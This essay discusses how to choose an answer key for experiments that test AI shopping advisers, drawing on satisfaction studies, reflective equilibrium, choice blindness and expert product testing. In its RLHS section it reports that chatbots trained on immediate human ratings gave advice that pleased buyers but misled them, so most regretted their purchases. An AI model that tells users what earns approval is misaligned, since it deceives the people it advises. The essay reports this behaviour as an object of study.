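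For some products, each buyer could try both options in random order, as the participants in the cold-water experiment did. Two weeks with each pair of headphones would show which pair a particular buyer prefers. But the first pair will affect how the second one sounds, and this method can't compare laser eye surgery with glasses, because the surgery can't be reversed.

Random assignment also requires buyers to follow the advice, and most shoppers don't. In *Straight to the Product*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) linked people's conversations with AI assistants to their later browsing at twenty large online retailers. They counted how often people who had not visited a store for a week went to the recommended product there within a day of getting an answer. The rate rose from 0.02 to 2.07 visits per 100 answers, so about 98 of every 100 answers still led to no such visit.

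Looking only at the people who followed the advice would bring back the original problem, because they chose to follow it. The experimenter has to either compare everyone assigned to one procedure with everyone assigned to the other, whatever they bought, or buy participants the product.

### How many buyers it takes

Suppose one procedure satisfies 80% of buyers and another 75%. The usual formula for the number of buyers needed in each group is:

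n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two satisfaction rates. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test with a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. This gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,090 buyers per group.

The number depends mostly on the size of the gap:

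| Satisfaction under the two procedures | Buyers needed per group |
| --- | --- |
| 85% and 75% | about 250 |
| 80% and 75% | about 1,090 |
| 78% and 75% | about 3,130 |
| 76% and 75% | about 29,000 |

The experiment needs 2,180 buyers in total for the five-point gap, while Ought's film-review experiment had 49 arguments. If the product is a $60 pair of headphones and the experimenter pays, the headphones alone cost about $131,000. Ought used about 56 judgments per argument across everything it tested. At that rate, the group that gets its advice from decomposition would need around 60,000 judgments.

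The experiment needs many more people if some buyers ignore the advice. If only half follow it, the gap shrinks to 2.5 points and each group needs about 4,400 people, roughly four times as many. If one in ten follows it, each group needs more than 100,000. Some people also won't answer the survey, which raises the number further and may bias the result if unhappy buyers are more likely to reply.

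When two procedures often recommend the same product, the experimenter can follow fewer purchases by running both procedures for every buyer and choosing between their recommendations at random only when they disagree. Suppose they disagree for 40% of buyers. If satisfaction depends only on the product, an overall gap of 5 points becomes a gap of 12.5 points among those buyers. If their satisfaction rates are 87.5% and 75%, about 150 buyers per group are enough. The experimenter would advise about 750 people but follow only 300 purchases. That seems feasible for a research group, though still a lot of work for one comparison.

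### What the adviser promised

Marketing researchers often explain satisfaction with Richard Oliver's expectancy-disconfirmation model. In this model, buyers form an expectation before the purchase, then are pleased if the product does better than expected and disappointed if it does worse. High expectations can also raise satisfaction directly, because people partly see what they expected to see, so the overall effect of a promise is hard to predict.

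This matters because the procedures under test consist largely of people making claims about products. Suppose two advisers recommend the same headphones, which have a 25-hour battery. One promises 30 hours and the other 20. If disappointment is the stronger effect, the adviser who promised 20 hours gets the higher score for the same recommendation.

The best evidence on this comes from a study of AI advisers. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training AI systems to give answers that people rate highly. They suspected that if people rate advice before they see the outcome, the training rewards advice that sounds good. They also tried a version in which the rater saw a simulated outcome before rating the advice. In both versions, another language model acted as the rater during training.

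They then tested the two resulting chatbots on 200 people. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a list of products whose features only the chatbot could see. Participants questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

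| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret, from returns | 64% | 23% |

The first rating didn't distinguish the two chatbots, but the second clearly did. This supports waiting to ask buyers how satisfied they are, and it suggests that catching a misleading adviser takes far fewer participants than comparing two decent ones. By the same kind of calculation as above, fewer than 30 participants per chatbot would have been enough for a gap this large and ratings this spread out.

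But none of the participants used a television at home. They learned one fact about a requirement that the experimenters had given them, and a real buyer may never find out that the advice was false. To separate the buyer's satisfaction with the product from the effect of the sales promise, an experimenter could have someone else judge the advice, as Ought's readers did with film reviews, and give the buyer the product with a short neutral description and no sales talk.

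### Liking what one chose

People may also come to like a product because they chose it. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm had participants rate several items, choose between two they had rated about equally, and then rate them again. Participants now rated the chosen item higher and the rejected one lower. Many later studies found the same pattern with this design, and most psychologists took it to mean that choosing changes preferences. If so, buyers might end up satisfied with almost anything, and later satisfaction would be a poor test of advice.

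Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that ratings moving apart after a choice doesn't show that the choice changed the person's preferences. Suppose someone rates two kettles at 60 out of 100, but accurate ratings would be 65 and 55. They will probably choose the one they like better. If they then rate the kettles again, this time accurately, the ratings will have moved ten points apart although their preferences never changed.

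Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, agreed that the flaw was serious and complained that researchers kept publishing studies with the old design. But Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof is incorrect as stated, although it holds in a special case. They also noted that ratings move apart in blind-choice experiments, where people pick without knowing what the options are, so the choice can't reveal an existing preference. *Past Decisions Do Affect Future Choices* also answers the critique.

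The effect therefore seems real, but the older studies probably overstate its size. Asking buyers for their reasons is unlikely to help correct for the effect. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* describes an experiment in which people tasted jams, picked a favourite, and then justified a different jam that the experimenters had secretly swapped in.

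Random assignment deals with part of the problem. If everyone likes their laptop a little more because they bought it, both groups' ratings rise and the difference between them stays about the same. This fails if the effect pushes nearly everyone to the top of the scale, because the difference shrinks and takes many more buyers to detect. It also fails if one procedure makes buyers feel more responsible for the choice. Someone who has spent an hour questioning two advisers may be more attached to the laptop than someone who received a one-line recommendation. An experimenter could check for this by giving some buyers the recommended product without telling them how it was chosen.

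### Getting used to it

Satisfaction changes as people get used to a product, and they are bad at predicting how. Kahneman and colleagues cite experiments in which people repeatedly ate ice cream or low-fat yogurt, or listened to music, for a week and failed to predict how their liking would change. People also tend to underestimate how much they get used to things, and many don't know that familiarity alone can make them like something more.

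A buyer's forecast in the shop can't replace a later report, which supports using later satisfaction as the standard. But the answer then depends on the date of the survey. A very bright television may please its owner in the first week and go unnoticed by the third month, while a keyboard with an unusual layout may be annoying at first and later become the owner's favourite. If people adapt to most differences, two procedures that looked different after a week may look the same after a year.

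It isn't obvious when to ask buyers how satisfied they are. Kahneman and colleagues give every moment equal weight, so on their view a week of delight counts, but much less than a year of mild annoyance. The experimenter could ask after a week, three months and a year, and decide beforehand how to combine the answers, so that they can't pick whichever date favours their procedure.

### Field experiments with AI shopping advice

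Companies run randomized experiments on AI shopping tools with far more people than any laboratory could recruit, though they mostly measure sales. *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, for example, reports an experiment on AI-generated summaries of reviews with 152,634 users of an Asian car-selling platform, from November 2024 to August 2025. The outcomes it lists are steps such as booking a dealer appointment and buying a car. The average car cost about $62,000, so these buyers had good reason to care whether they would be satisfied later.

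Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, analyzed seven experiments that a large cross-border online retailer ran in 2023 and 2024. For four of them, they also measured two outcomes after the purchase, returns within a year and the share of ratings with four or five stars. The closest thing to advice was a chatbot that answered questions before a purchase, while the comparison group got an automatic message that no service was available.

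| AI tool | Change in sales | Returns and ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot before purchase | +16.3% | Share of positive ratings up 4.5% (weak evidence); no significant change in returns |
| Interpreting search queries | +2.9% | No significant change |
| Product descriptions | +2.1% | Returns down 3.9% |
| Push messages | +1.6% (not significant) | Returns down 11.4% |

Fang and colleagues conclude that the extra sales did not reduce satisfaction, though they call this evidence useful but imperfect. The result for push messages looks surprisingly large, because only about 40% of the people in that group received AI-written messages. If these messages caused the whole drop in returns, returns fell by more than a quarter among the people who received them.

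Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistant in Online Shopping*, found a similar pattern on a platform where hosts sell products by live video. Shoppers with access to an AI assistant that answered their questions bought 3% more, and the return rate was 12.55% lower. The assistant apparently made them feel better informed and more certain, although it sometimes interrupted the video.

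These results are encouraging, but random assignment doesn't make the buyers in the two groups comparable. Only people who buy can return or rate a product, and the AI tools changed who bought. The chatbot raised the share of people who made a purchase by 21.7%, and the extra buyers may be easier or harder to please than the rest. An experiment could avoid this problem by surveying everyone assigned to either group, including those who bought nothing.

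## The case for the buyer's considered preference

Satisfaction surveys are a weak source for the right answer because each buyer lives with only one product. Before the purchase, a buyer can still compare two laptops, and some people would define the right answer as the laptop the buyer would choose with the relevant facts, enough time to think and some help in spotting mistakes. The experimenter collects that choice and uses it as the answer key.

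The buyer's considered preference is a better answer key than sales records in some cases. The patient who forgot the electric shock has no preference between the two toasters, but would have one after reading a safety report.

Unlike later satisfaction, a considered preference also gives each question a right answer, so an experimenter could list the wrong recommendations and brief a malicious adviser. The buyer has to research each question only once, even if two procedures answer it. The right answer is available within days, even for laser eye surgery.

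The weak point is that the choice still rests on a forecast, and someone who has read every review of a keyboard may hate the keys after a month. A supporter can reply that the buyer has learned a new fact, which has changed their considered preference. If "the facts" include everything that will happen with the product, the two standards mostly agree, except where buyers want something other than contentment. Examples are the smoke alarm and a buyer who prefers a scratchy coat made by well-paid workers to a soft one made by badly paid workers.

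### Reflective equilibrium

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes an ideal version of this standard. Irving and Askell expect people's direct answers to go wrong for several reasons, including cognitive biases, missing expertise and questions that take more reasoning than a person can manage. For them, the right answer is the one a person would give if someone pointed out their biases and they had all the knowledge in the world and unlimited time. They call this reflective equilibrium, a term philosophers more often use for a state in which someone's general principles and particular judgments fit together.

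Nobody can run this procedure, so an experimenter would have to use a rough version, such as an afternoon with test reports and a knowledgeable friend. This is a problem when testing debate, because Irving and Askell present debate as another way of approximating the same ideal. If the debate leads the judge to laptop A and an afternoon of research leads the buyer to laptop B, laptop A may still be the right answer. The buyer's answer can serve as the answer key only if it is plausibly closer to the ideal, so the buyer should get much more time and information than the judge had.

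Irving and Askell also say it is unclear whether the ideal is well defined for humans. They cite the economist Robert Sugden, who denies that each of us contains a perfectly rational person whose choices get distorted before we act on them. If he is right, removing a buyer's errors may not reveal a preference the buyer already had. A buyer who thinks for another hour about the blue coat and the green one may change their mind again, and their final choice may depend on which review they read last.

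Irving and Askell expect people to keep disagreeing even at reflective equilibrium. This does no harm for most purchases, since the traveller and the video editor don't need to want the same laptop, but it would matter for a couple choosing a sofa. Irving and Askell also think inaction is usually a safe fallback when doubt remains. They are writing about long-term AI safety, but a shopper can usually wait too, so an experimenter should let buyers answer "neither" or "not yet".

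### A fast answer and a slow one

The simplest way to collect a considered preference is to ask twice. The buyer picks from a shortlist after a minute, then researches the products and picks again. The second pick is treated as the right answer, and the first is a baseline. If buyers' first picks match their second picks 85% of the time, a procedure that also scores 85% has done no better than the buyers' first impressions. The buyer shouldn't watch the advisers argue before making the second pick, because the arguments might change the buyer's mind, so other people would have to judge the arguments using the buyer's written description.

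In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues collected fast and slow answers in this way, mostly to questions of fact. One of their examples is a student looking for a video lecture. Clicks and likes mostly record fast judgments, but the student would prefer the judgment of someone who had checked the lecture against its sources. If a check takes five hours, though, collecting millions of them is impractical. Evans and colleagues hoped to collect many fast judgments and a few slow ones, and to train a system to predict the slow ones. In a related set of slides, *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans describes a possible use, an AI agent that takes whichever action would get the highest approval after slow judgment.

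Participants did two main tasks. In one they judged claims about quantities, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, without looking anything up. In the other they judged whether a political statement was true, and they could search the web. For the claims about quantities, they gave a probability within 15 seconds and could revise it during the next 60 seconds and again during a final 180. For the political statements, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. More than 800 people supplied about 25,000 judgments.

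Slow answers were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than the team had hoped. The table gives the average squared error of several ways of predicting a person's slow answer. For example, predicting 50% for someone whose slow answer is 90% gives an error of 0.16.

| Prediction of the slow answer | Political statements | Estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always 50% | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Best method, trained with all the slow answers | 0.123 | 0.098 |
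| Best method, with about 97% of the slow answers hidden | 0.127 | 0.112 |
| The true answer, with full confidence | 0.242 | 0.216 |

With almost all the slow answers hidden, the best method kept roughly two thirds of its small advantage over guessing 50%. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to use fewer slow answers, although it may only have happened because the fast and slow answers were so alike. Evans and colleagues call the data problematic and unlikely to make a good test.

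The last row is also the average squared error of the slow answers, because the gap between an answer and the truth is the same whichever one we treat as the prediction. Answering 50% to everything would score 0.25. After up to eight minutes of thought and research, participants scored 0.242 on the political statements. They had become more confident without becoming much more accurate, so taking longer doesn't by itself make an answer a good answer key.

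The method that did best with all the data used neither the wording of the question nor the identity of the person answering. In a purchase experiment, it would predict the same laptop for the traveller and the video editor. Evans and colleagues had wanted to use differences between people, but the differences they found were hard to distinguish from noise. They couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds of participants were all equally skilled.

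A third task was much closer to a purchase. The team asked machine learning researchers how useful a paper would be for their own research, which depends on the researcher as well as the paper. Ought's project page, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, gives the example of whether the researcher prefers detailed proofs or explanations in words. The app promised paper recommendations in return, and its website described the aim as predicting "human preferences after deliberation". Too few volunteers took part to provide enough data. The 2018 report mentions the task only in a footnote, which adds that some variant would be worth doing.

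Ought later discontinued the app. It had seen the project as a step toward distillation, training a fast system to imitate slower and better human judgment. Factored cognition was supposed to improve that judgment. Evans and colleagues recommended collecting more data from each person, and using tasks that need more thinking and questions without an objective answer, such as whether a reader learned anything from a book. The preference experiment that Ought planned after its reading-comprehension work would have fitted this description.

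### Giving buyers a reason to mean it

Evans and colleagues also couldn't find a way to pay online workers that made them try hard without looking up the estimates, so they relied on volunteers. Motivating people should be easier with purchases, because buyers are supposed to look things up and the product itself can be the reward.

Market researchers have developed this idea within conjoint analysis, a method that estimates a buyer's weights from choices among made-up products. A participant might choose between a $900 laptop with a long battery life and a $700 one with a short battery life, then between other pairs. The researcher finds the weights that best explain the choices. Participants never have to state a weight, but they have little reason to think hard, since nothing depends on their answers.

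In an incentive-aligned version, participants may receive the product that their answers imply. Ding, Grewal and Liechty compared this with a hypothetical version in *Incentive-aligned conjoint analysis* (2005), using dinner specials in a Chinese restaurant at dinnertime. They then used the answers from each version to predict choices that hadn't gone into the estimates. The incentive-aligned answers predicted better, and Ding and colleagues describe the evidence as strong.

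When the products in the questions are made up, the experimenter can't give participants the one they choose. Ding (2007), in *An Incentive-Aligned Mechanism for Conjoint Analysis*, solved this with a method that needs only one real version of the product. The researcher uses the participant's answers to estimate how much they would pay for that version, then draws a price at random. If the estimate is at least as high as the price, the participant buys at that price.

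Suppose someone values a music player at $200. If their careless answers imply a value of $150 and the price is $170, they miss a purchase that would have left them $30 better off. If their answers imply $250 and the price is $230, they pay $30 more than the player is worth to them. Nobody can expect to gain by answering untruthfully if everyone else answers truthfully. In a test with iPods, the method predicted purchases substantially better than a standard conjoint study.

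Participants find this method hard to understand, and it requires an estimate of what money is worth to them. *A simple mechanism to incentive-align conjoint experiments*, a follow-up by Dong, Ding and Huber, therefore uses the answers to rank several real products. The ranking method also predicted substantially better than hypothetical choices did.

These results support giving buyers a real stake in their choices, but a stake doesn't teach them about the options. A diner who has never tried a dish doesn't learn how it tastes from knowing they may have to eat it. By itself, conjoint analysis predicts what people will buy, which is what a seller wants to know. To express a considered preference, the buyer would need to research the options first and then make a choice they might actually receive. A 1 in 50 chance of receiving a $1,000 laptop would cost the experimenter about $20 per participant.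 Eye surgery can't be offered as a prize in the same way, so the experimenter would have to rely on hypothetical answers.

### Buyers who disagree with themselves

Even a sincere and well-informed buyer may answer differently on another day. Suppose that buyers who face the same two-way choice twice pick the same product 80% of the time. (The figure is only for illustration.) Suppose also that each answer has the same chance e of missing the buyer's true preference, and that the two errors are independent. The answers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

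(1 − e)² + e² = 0.80

The solution below one half is e = (1 − √0.6) / 2, or about 0.113. Each answer is wrong about 11% of the time, so a procedure that always found the true preference would match the key only about 89% of the time.

| Buyers who repeat their choice | Answers that are wrong | Best possible score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 2.6% | 97.4% |
| 90% | 5.3% | 94.7% |
| 80% | 11.3% | 88.7% |
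| 70% | 18.4% | 81.6% |
| 60% | 27.6% | 72.4% |

In the laptop example, under the choice model that Defresne and colleagues used, the traveller would pick A over B about 89% of the time, and so would make the same choice twice about 81% of the time. The buyer with a battery weight of 0.30 would do so about 50% of the time, the same as if they chose at random.

An unreliable answer key also shrinks the measured difference between procedures. If one procedure finds the true preference 80% of the time and another 75%, they score about 73% and 69% against a key with 11% errors. If each procedure gets its own questions, detecting the smaller gap takes about 2,100 questions per procedure, compared with 1,090 with an error-free key.

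The 89% is optimistic because it assumes that all choices are equally hard. Suppose that 60% of choices are so clear that buyers always repeat them, and the other 40% are toss-ups. Buyers still repeat 80% of their choices overall, but a perfect procedure scores only 80%, because it matches the key on all the clear choices and half of the toss-ups. Buyers would lose almost nothing from its misses, which are all toss-ups, and this is another reason to score procedures by regret where possible.

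Independence is the more worrying assumption. A buyer who misreads the same specification twice will give the same wrong answer twice, and a buyer who remembers the first answer may just repeat it. Both raise the repeat rate without making the answer key more accurate. Asking three times and taking the majority would cut the error rate from 11.3% to 3.5% if the errors were independent, but it would not correct a misreading the buyer repeats each time.

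Surveys may also make buyers look less consistent than they are. Selove and Hauser point out that if people answer a survey more carelessly than they shop, a firm will overestimate the noise in their choices. An experimenter who measured the repeat rate with hypothetical questions could make the same mistake and set the best possible score too low.

### When buyers miss a swap

A buyer who gives the same answer twice might still not know what they chose, or why. Johansson and colleagues raised this worry with an experiment published in 2005, which *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2010) summarizes. Participants saw pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive one. On some trials, the experimenters used a card trick to hand them the photograph they hadn't chosen. Across all conditions, participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps. Johansson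 and colleagues call this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

In the second experiment, 180 shoppers at a supermarket in Lund, Sweden, compared two jams by taste and two teas by smell, without labels. The jars had a lid at each end and a divider in the middle, so an experimenter could turn one over and serve the other product. The shoppers then sampled their "choice" again and explained why they preferred it.

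Shoppers noticed about 14% of the swaps at once. Hall and colleagues also counted a swap as detected if the shopper said afterwards that they had noticed it, or only remarked that the taste or smell seemed stronger, weaker or otherwise different. That brought the total to about a third for each product. Even for the most different pairs, such as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam, shoppers detected no more than half of the swaps.

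Hall and colleagues promised half the shoppers a jar or packet of whatever they chose, expecting them to pay more attention. The promise made no difference for jam. For tea, shoppers promised a gift detected 19.6% of the swaps, while the others detected 46.3%. A free packet of tea is a small stake, and the result went against the prediction, so it may be a fluke. But incentive-aligned studies depend on real rewards making people attentive, and this result suggests that they don't always do so.

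In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried a similar swap on 50 people who were choosing the better of two AI responses, the kind of judgment used to train chatbots. When participants were justifying a choice, the page sometimes showed the response they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. They objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of their swaps.

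One reply is that the shoppers had only a spoonful of unlabelled jam and a few minutes, so their choices were far from considered. They also noticed more swaps when the products were less alike. Some people may notice a swap and say nothing. Wu cites measurements of pupil size that suggest covert awareness, and found that some participants who hadn't objected gave justifications that fitted their original choice. Wu thinks this makes no difference to anyone who only collects the answers, because the wrong label goes into the data either way. It does matter to whether buyers have preferences at all. Failing to notice a swap shows that people keep poor track of their choices, but they may still have had a good reason for choosing as they did.

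A buyer's signature under "You chose laptop B" is therefore weak evidence that they chose it. Wu also notes that in earlier experiments, swapping people's choices affected their later ones, so showing buyers a wrong record could change their next answer too. It seems safer to ask the whole question again without mentioning the first answer. A buyer's reasons don't guarantee that the record is right either, and asking for them may change the choice.

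### Whether there is a single ranking to find

All of this assumes that the buyer has a stable ranking of the products that better questions would reveal. Theories of rational choice usually assume the same. The ranking shouldn't depend on how someone describes the options, how they ask the question, or what else is on the shelf, but psychologists have found that people's choices depend on all three.

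In a problem devised by the psychologist Christopher Hsee, people set salaries for programmers applying for a job. One has written 10 programs in a special language, and the other has written 70 but has lower grades. People who see both candidates offer more to the one with 70 programs. When each person sees only one candidate, the one with 10 programs gets the higher offer. An experimenter who wanted to know which candidate people "really" prefer would get a different answer key from each method.

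Some of these reversals are sensible. Few people know how many programs a typical candidate has written, so they infer it from the candidates they see. In a later experiment, participants saw one or both candidates and estimated the usual range of experience. The experimenters gave these estimates to new participants, who each saw a single candidate, and the same reversal appeared. The preferences had followed from beliefs about the market. Someone comparing two sound systems on "total harmonic distortion" is unlikely to know the usual range either, and an experimenter can help by stating it before asking. People also get information from a shop's default option, which they tend to read as a recommendation.

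More facts won't help if the buyer's ranking has gaps. Suppose a buyer can't choose between a trip to Alaska and a trip to Bali. If they valued the trips equally, a $10 discount on Alaska should settle it, but many people would still be undecided. They neither prefer one trip nor value the two equally. Some economists and philosophers think a rational person's ranking can be incomplete in this way. Such a buyer could choose Alaska on Monday and Bali on Thursday without making a mistake, so an answer key with one right answer would mark one of those choices wrong for no reason.

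Defenders of the standard can accept this and use a looser answer key. The experimenter would ask the buyer in several settings, changing the order of the products, the wording and the other options on the list. A recommendation would count as acceptable if the buyer chose that product in at least one fair setting. But close questions would then stop testing anything. With a battery weight of 0.30, laptops A and B would probably both pass, and only C would be wrong, which an experimenter can determine without asking the buyer.

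## The case for expert tests and reviews

Testers can learn a lot about laptops A and B without asking the buyer anything, by running down the batteries, timing a video export and weighing both machines. On the expert-test view, the right purchase is the product that does best when competent testers compare it with its rivals, so an experimenter can use their ranking as ground truth.

The main argument for this standard is that testers can measure things buyers never notice. The owner of a defective smoke alarm may be satisfied with it, but a tester can light a fire near it and see whether it goes off.

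Testers also finish their work before anyone buys, so an adviser who argues well or promises too much can't change the result.

Other people have also already paid for the tests. Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit, expects to spend more than $30 million in a year testing, rating and reviewing over 10,000 products and services, or roughly $3,000 each, according to its *Research & Testing*. It accepts no advertising. It also accepts no free samples, and its shoppers pay full price in ordinary shops, so a manufacturer can't send in a specially chosen unit.

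### How testers turn measurements into one score

Consumer Reports finds out what its members care about in a product, writes a test procedure, then buys the products and puts them all through the same tests. It combines the results into an Overall Score. For appliances and electronics, its *Rating Methods* lists the maximum share of the score as 100% for laboratory tests, 40% for data privacy and security, 20% for predicted reliability and 5% for owner satisfaction. The shares vary by category. Reliability generally counts for more in large appliances than in electronics, and privacy counts for more in routers than in coffee makers.

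The Australian consumer organization CHOICE publishes its exact weights for laptops. CHOICE's *How we test laptops and tablets* gives new ones, which it had adopted by May 2026:

| Attribute | Weight in October 2025 | Weight since the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ease of use | 35% | 30% |
| Battery life | 20% | 20% |
| Performance | 20% | 20% |
| Display | 20% | 20% |
| Audio quality | 5% | 5% |
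| Wi-Fi performance | none | 5% |

The change is small, but it can reverse a ranking. Suppose two laptops are equal on everything except ease of use and Wi-Fi. The first scores 80 out of 100 for ease of use and 40 for Wi-Fi, and the second scores 75 and 90. Under the old weights the first laptop leads by 1.75 points, and under the new ones the second leads by 1 point. CHOICE applied the new weights to models it had already tested, so an experimenter who marked the same debate before and after the change could get different verdicts.

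Even the measurements depend on testers' choices. CHOICE tests the battery under heavy use, at full brightness and maximum performance, then adjusts for how bright the screen is. Consumer NZ's *How we test laptops* describes playing a high-definition video on a loop, and its battery score also covers recharging time. A traveller who writes with the screen dimmed and the Wi-Fi off would get a different battery life than either test measures. CHOICE measures how hot the underside gets but leaves this out of the rating, while Consumer NZ counts heat as part of ease of use.

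Laboratory tests also can't show whether a new laptop will last five years, so Consumer Reports and Consumer NZ ask owners. Both rate reliability by brand rather than by model, and Consumer NZ assumes that a brand is average if it has fewer than 30 responses for it. Consumer NZ's 2026 figures come from 3,009 laptop owners. According to its *Buying Guide 2026*, Consumer Reports also counts how many owners are extremely likely to recommend the product or buy it again, so later satisfaction slightly affects the expert score. An experimenter who wants to keep the two standards separate could use Which?, a British organization that calculates its laptop scores only from laboratory measurements and ratings.

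### One ranking for every buyer

Suppose a tester gives battery life a weight of 0.3, speed 0.4 and lightness 0.3. Laptop A then scores 7.1 and laptop B 6.6, so the tester recommends A. That recommendation is right for the traveller but wrong for the video editor, who loses 1.7 points by following it.

It is possible to work out exactly which buyers the ranking suits. If b is a buyer's battery weight and s their speed weight, the weight for lightness is 1 − b − s, and A's lead over B is:

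4b − 4s + 3(1 − b − s) = 3 + b − 7s

A is therefore the better laptop whenever s is below (3 + b) / 7. This threshold is 0.43 for a buyer who doesn't care about battery life and 0.50 for one who cares only about battery life and speed. If all combinations of weights were equally common, A would be right for five out of seven buyers. Real weights won't be spread so evenly, and at a film school, where most buyers may care a lot about speed, the tester might be wrong about almost everybody.

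Testers know that one set of weights doesn't suit everyone. Consumer Reports scores rear-seat access the same way for every car but gives it little weight for sports cars. A laptop tester could likewise publish one ranking for travel and another for editing. That would help buyers with one of those needs but be less useful to an editor who travels.

### Expert measurements and the buyer's own weights

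A better repair is to let testers do the measuring and leave the combining to the buyer:

1. Testers report hours of battery life, export times and weights in kilograms for each laptop.
2. The buyer rules out any laptop that fails a requirement, such as running the editing software.
3. The buyer says how much the remaining differences matter to them, which gives the scores and the weights.
4. The experimenter adds up the totals and treats the highest as the right answer.

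The right answer is now A for the traveller and B for the editor. The buyer still has to supply weights, which remains difficult, but testers' data can narrow down what the experimenter needs to ask. To decide between A and B, the experimenter usually needs to know only whether speed makes up about half of the decision.

The repair needs the separate measurements as well as the published subscores. *What's behind our computer Ratings?*, a 2016 Consumer Reports page, describes a single portability score based on battery life and weight. A buyer who wants long battery life but never carries the laptop couldn't separate the two from that score.

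For decomposition research, the biggest gain is that the experimenter can now check most of the tree against the testers' results, including the answers to all nine subquestions about laptops. If a helper reports six hours of battery life and the testers measured eleven, the experimenter has found the mistake. If all nine answers are right and the recommendation is still wrong, the fault is in how the answers were weighed. Failures should therefore be easier to diagnose than they were for Ought.

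If the advisers have read the same tests, an honest adviser could win by quoting the published ranking, and the experiment would become another reading-comprehension task. The experimenter could prevent this by giving the advisers only shop pages and manufacturers' specifications. This is harder with AI advisers, whose training data may include published rankings, so tests that haven't been published yet would be safer.

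### Do star ratings agree with the tests?

Consumer Reports thinks star ratings are a poor replacement for laboratory tests, though experimenters might want to use them because they cover far more products than any laboratory can. In Nieman Reports' *Critical Condition*, a Consumer Reports writer describes "Dutchie", an Amazon reviewer who praised his inexpensive Amana dishwasher. Consumer Reports had found the same model very noisy and only fair at cleaning, and put it at the bottom of its ratings of 207 machines. The writer points out that a typical owner can compare a new dishwasher only with the one it replaced.

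Dutchie chose well, though, if the standard is later satisfaction. A tester would say that he doesn't know how much better other machines are, but Dutchie might answer that he got the cheap machine he wanted.

*Navigating by the Stars* (de Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, 2016) reports the largest comparison, covering 1,272 products in 120 categories where products differ mainly in quality rather than in appeal to personal taste, such as car seats, smoke alarms and blood pressure monitors. According to CU Boulder (2016), de Langhe's university, the product with the higher average rating on Amazon did better in objective tests only 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Average ratings also did not predict resale prices.

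If the two sets of scores are jointly normal with correlation r, they rank a random pair of products the same way with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. Agreement of 57% then corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22.

If the testers are right, star ratings are nearly useless as an answer key. Procedures with true scores of 80% and 75% would get 54.2% and 53.5% against a key that is wrong 43% of the time, and detecting that gap would take about 80,000 questions per procedure.

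Several marketing researchers published replies to the study. Itamar Simonson asked whether objective performance matters. It obviously does for a smoke alarm, and de Langhe and colleagues answered in *Star Wars* (2016) that they think it matters more generally. Robert Kozinets observed that the study covers only a small part of what consumers experience, and de Langhe and colleagues agreed.

Winer and Fader (2016), in *Objective vs. Online Ratings*, found the low correlation unsurprising for several reasons, including that people who rate products differ in what they want and how they use them. For example, if travellers buy laptop A, editors buy laptop B and both groups are delighted, both laptops get five stars, while the tester who uses the fixed weights still ranks A higher. Nobody has made a mistake, but the stars don't show how the tester ranks the laptops.

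Winer and Fader also asked why the low correlation matters, since buyers use several sources and do better when those sources are uncorrelated. If test scores and star ratings measure different things and the buyer cares about both, each adds something. But if both are meant to measure the same quality, they should agree, and a low correlation means that at least one of them is inaccurate. Suppose test scores correlate with true quality at 0.9 and the errors in the two sources are independent. Star ratings would then correlate with true quality at only 0.24, and a buyer who added them to the test scores could predict 81.2% of the variation in quality, up from 81.0%.

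### Who rates, and what they compare with

Some problems with star ratings seem fixable. In *User-Generated Star Ratings Are Not Inherently Comparable*, Meister and Reinholtz (2022) list small numbers of reviews (citing Powell and colleagues, 2017, among others) and the self-selection of reviewers (citing Li and Hitt, 2008). They think platforms could overcome both by getting more people, and a more representative group, to post ratings.

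An average of only a few ratings can have a large sampling error. If individual ratings of a product typically vary by 1.2 stars around its average, an average of eight ratings has a standard error of about 0.42 stars, compared with 0.04 for an average of 800. So a kettle with 4.6 stars from eight people and one with 4.4 from 800 may well be equally good.

More ratings don't correct for self-selection, though, if the same sort of people keep posting them. A product might have 1,000 buyers, of whom 200 are delighted, 700 are content and 100 are angry. If 10% of the delighted buyers, 2% of the content ones and 20% of the angry ones post a rating, the shop receives 20, 14 and 20 ratings. Angry buyers would then post 37% of the ratings, although they are 10% of the buyers. A laboratory avoids this because the testers score every product they buy.

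Meister and Reinholtz were more worried about something else. People rate a product on its own, but shoppers use the ratings to compare products. To isolate this problem, they paid online workers to count zeros in grids of ones and zeros, with a bonus for each correct answer. There were two versions of the task, which differed only in the bonus:

| Version | Bonus with 90% probability | Bonus with 10% probability | Average rating |
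| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better | 5¢ | 25¢ | 3.73 stars |
| Worse | 5¢ | 4¢ | 4.44 stars |

The worse task was dominated, since it never paid more than the better one. But most people in both groups received 5¢, which disappointed those who had hoped for 25¢ and pleased those who could have got 4¢.
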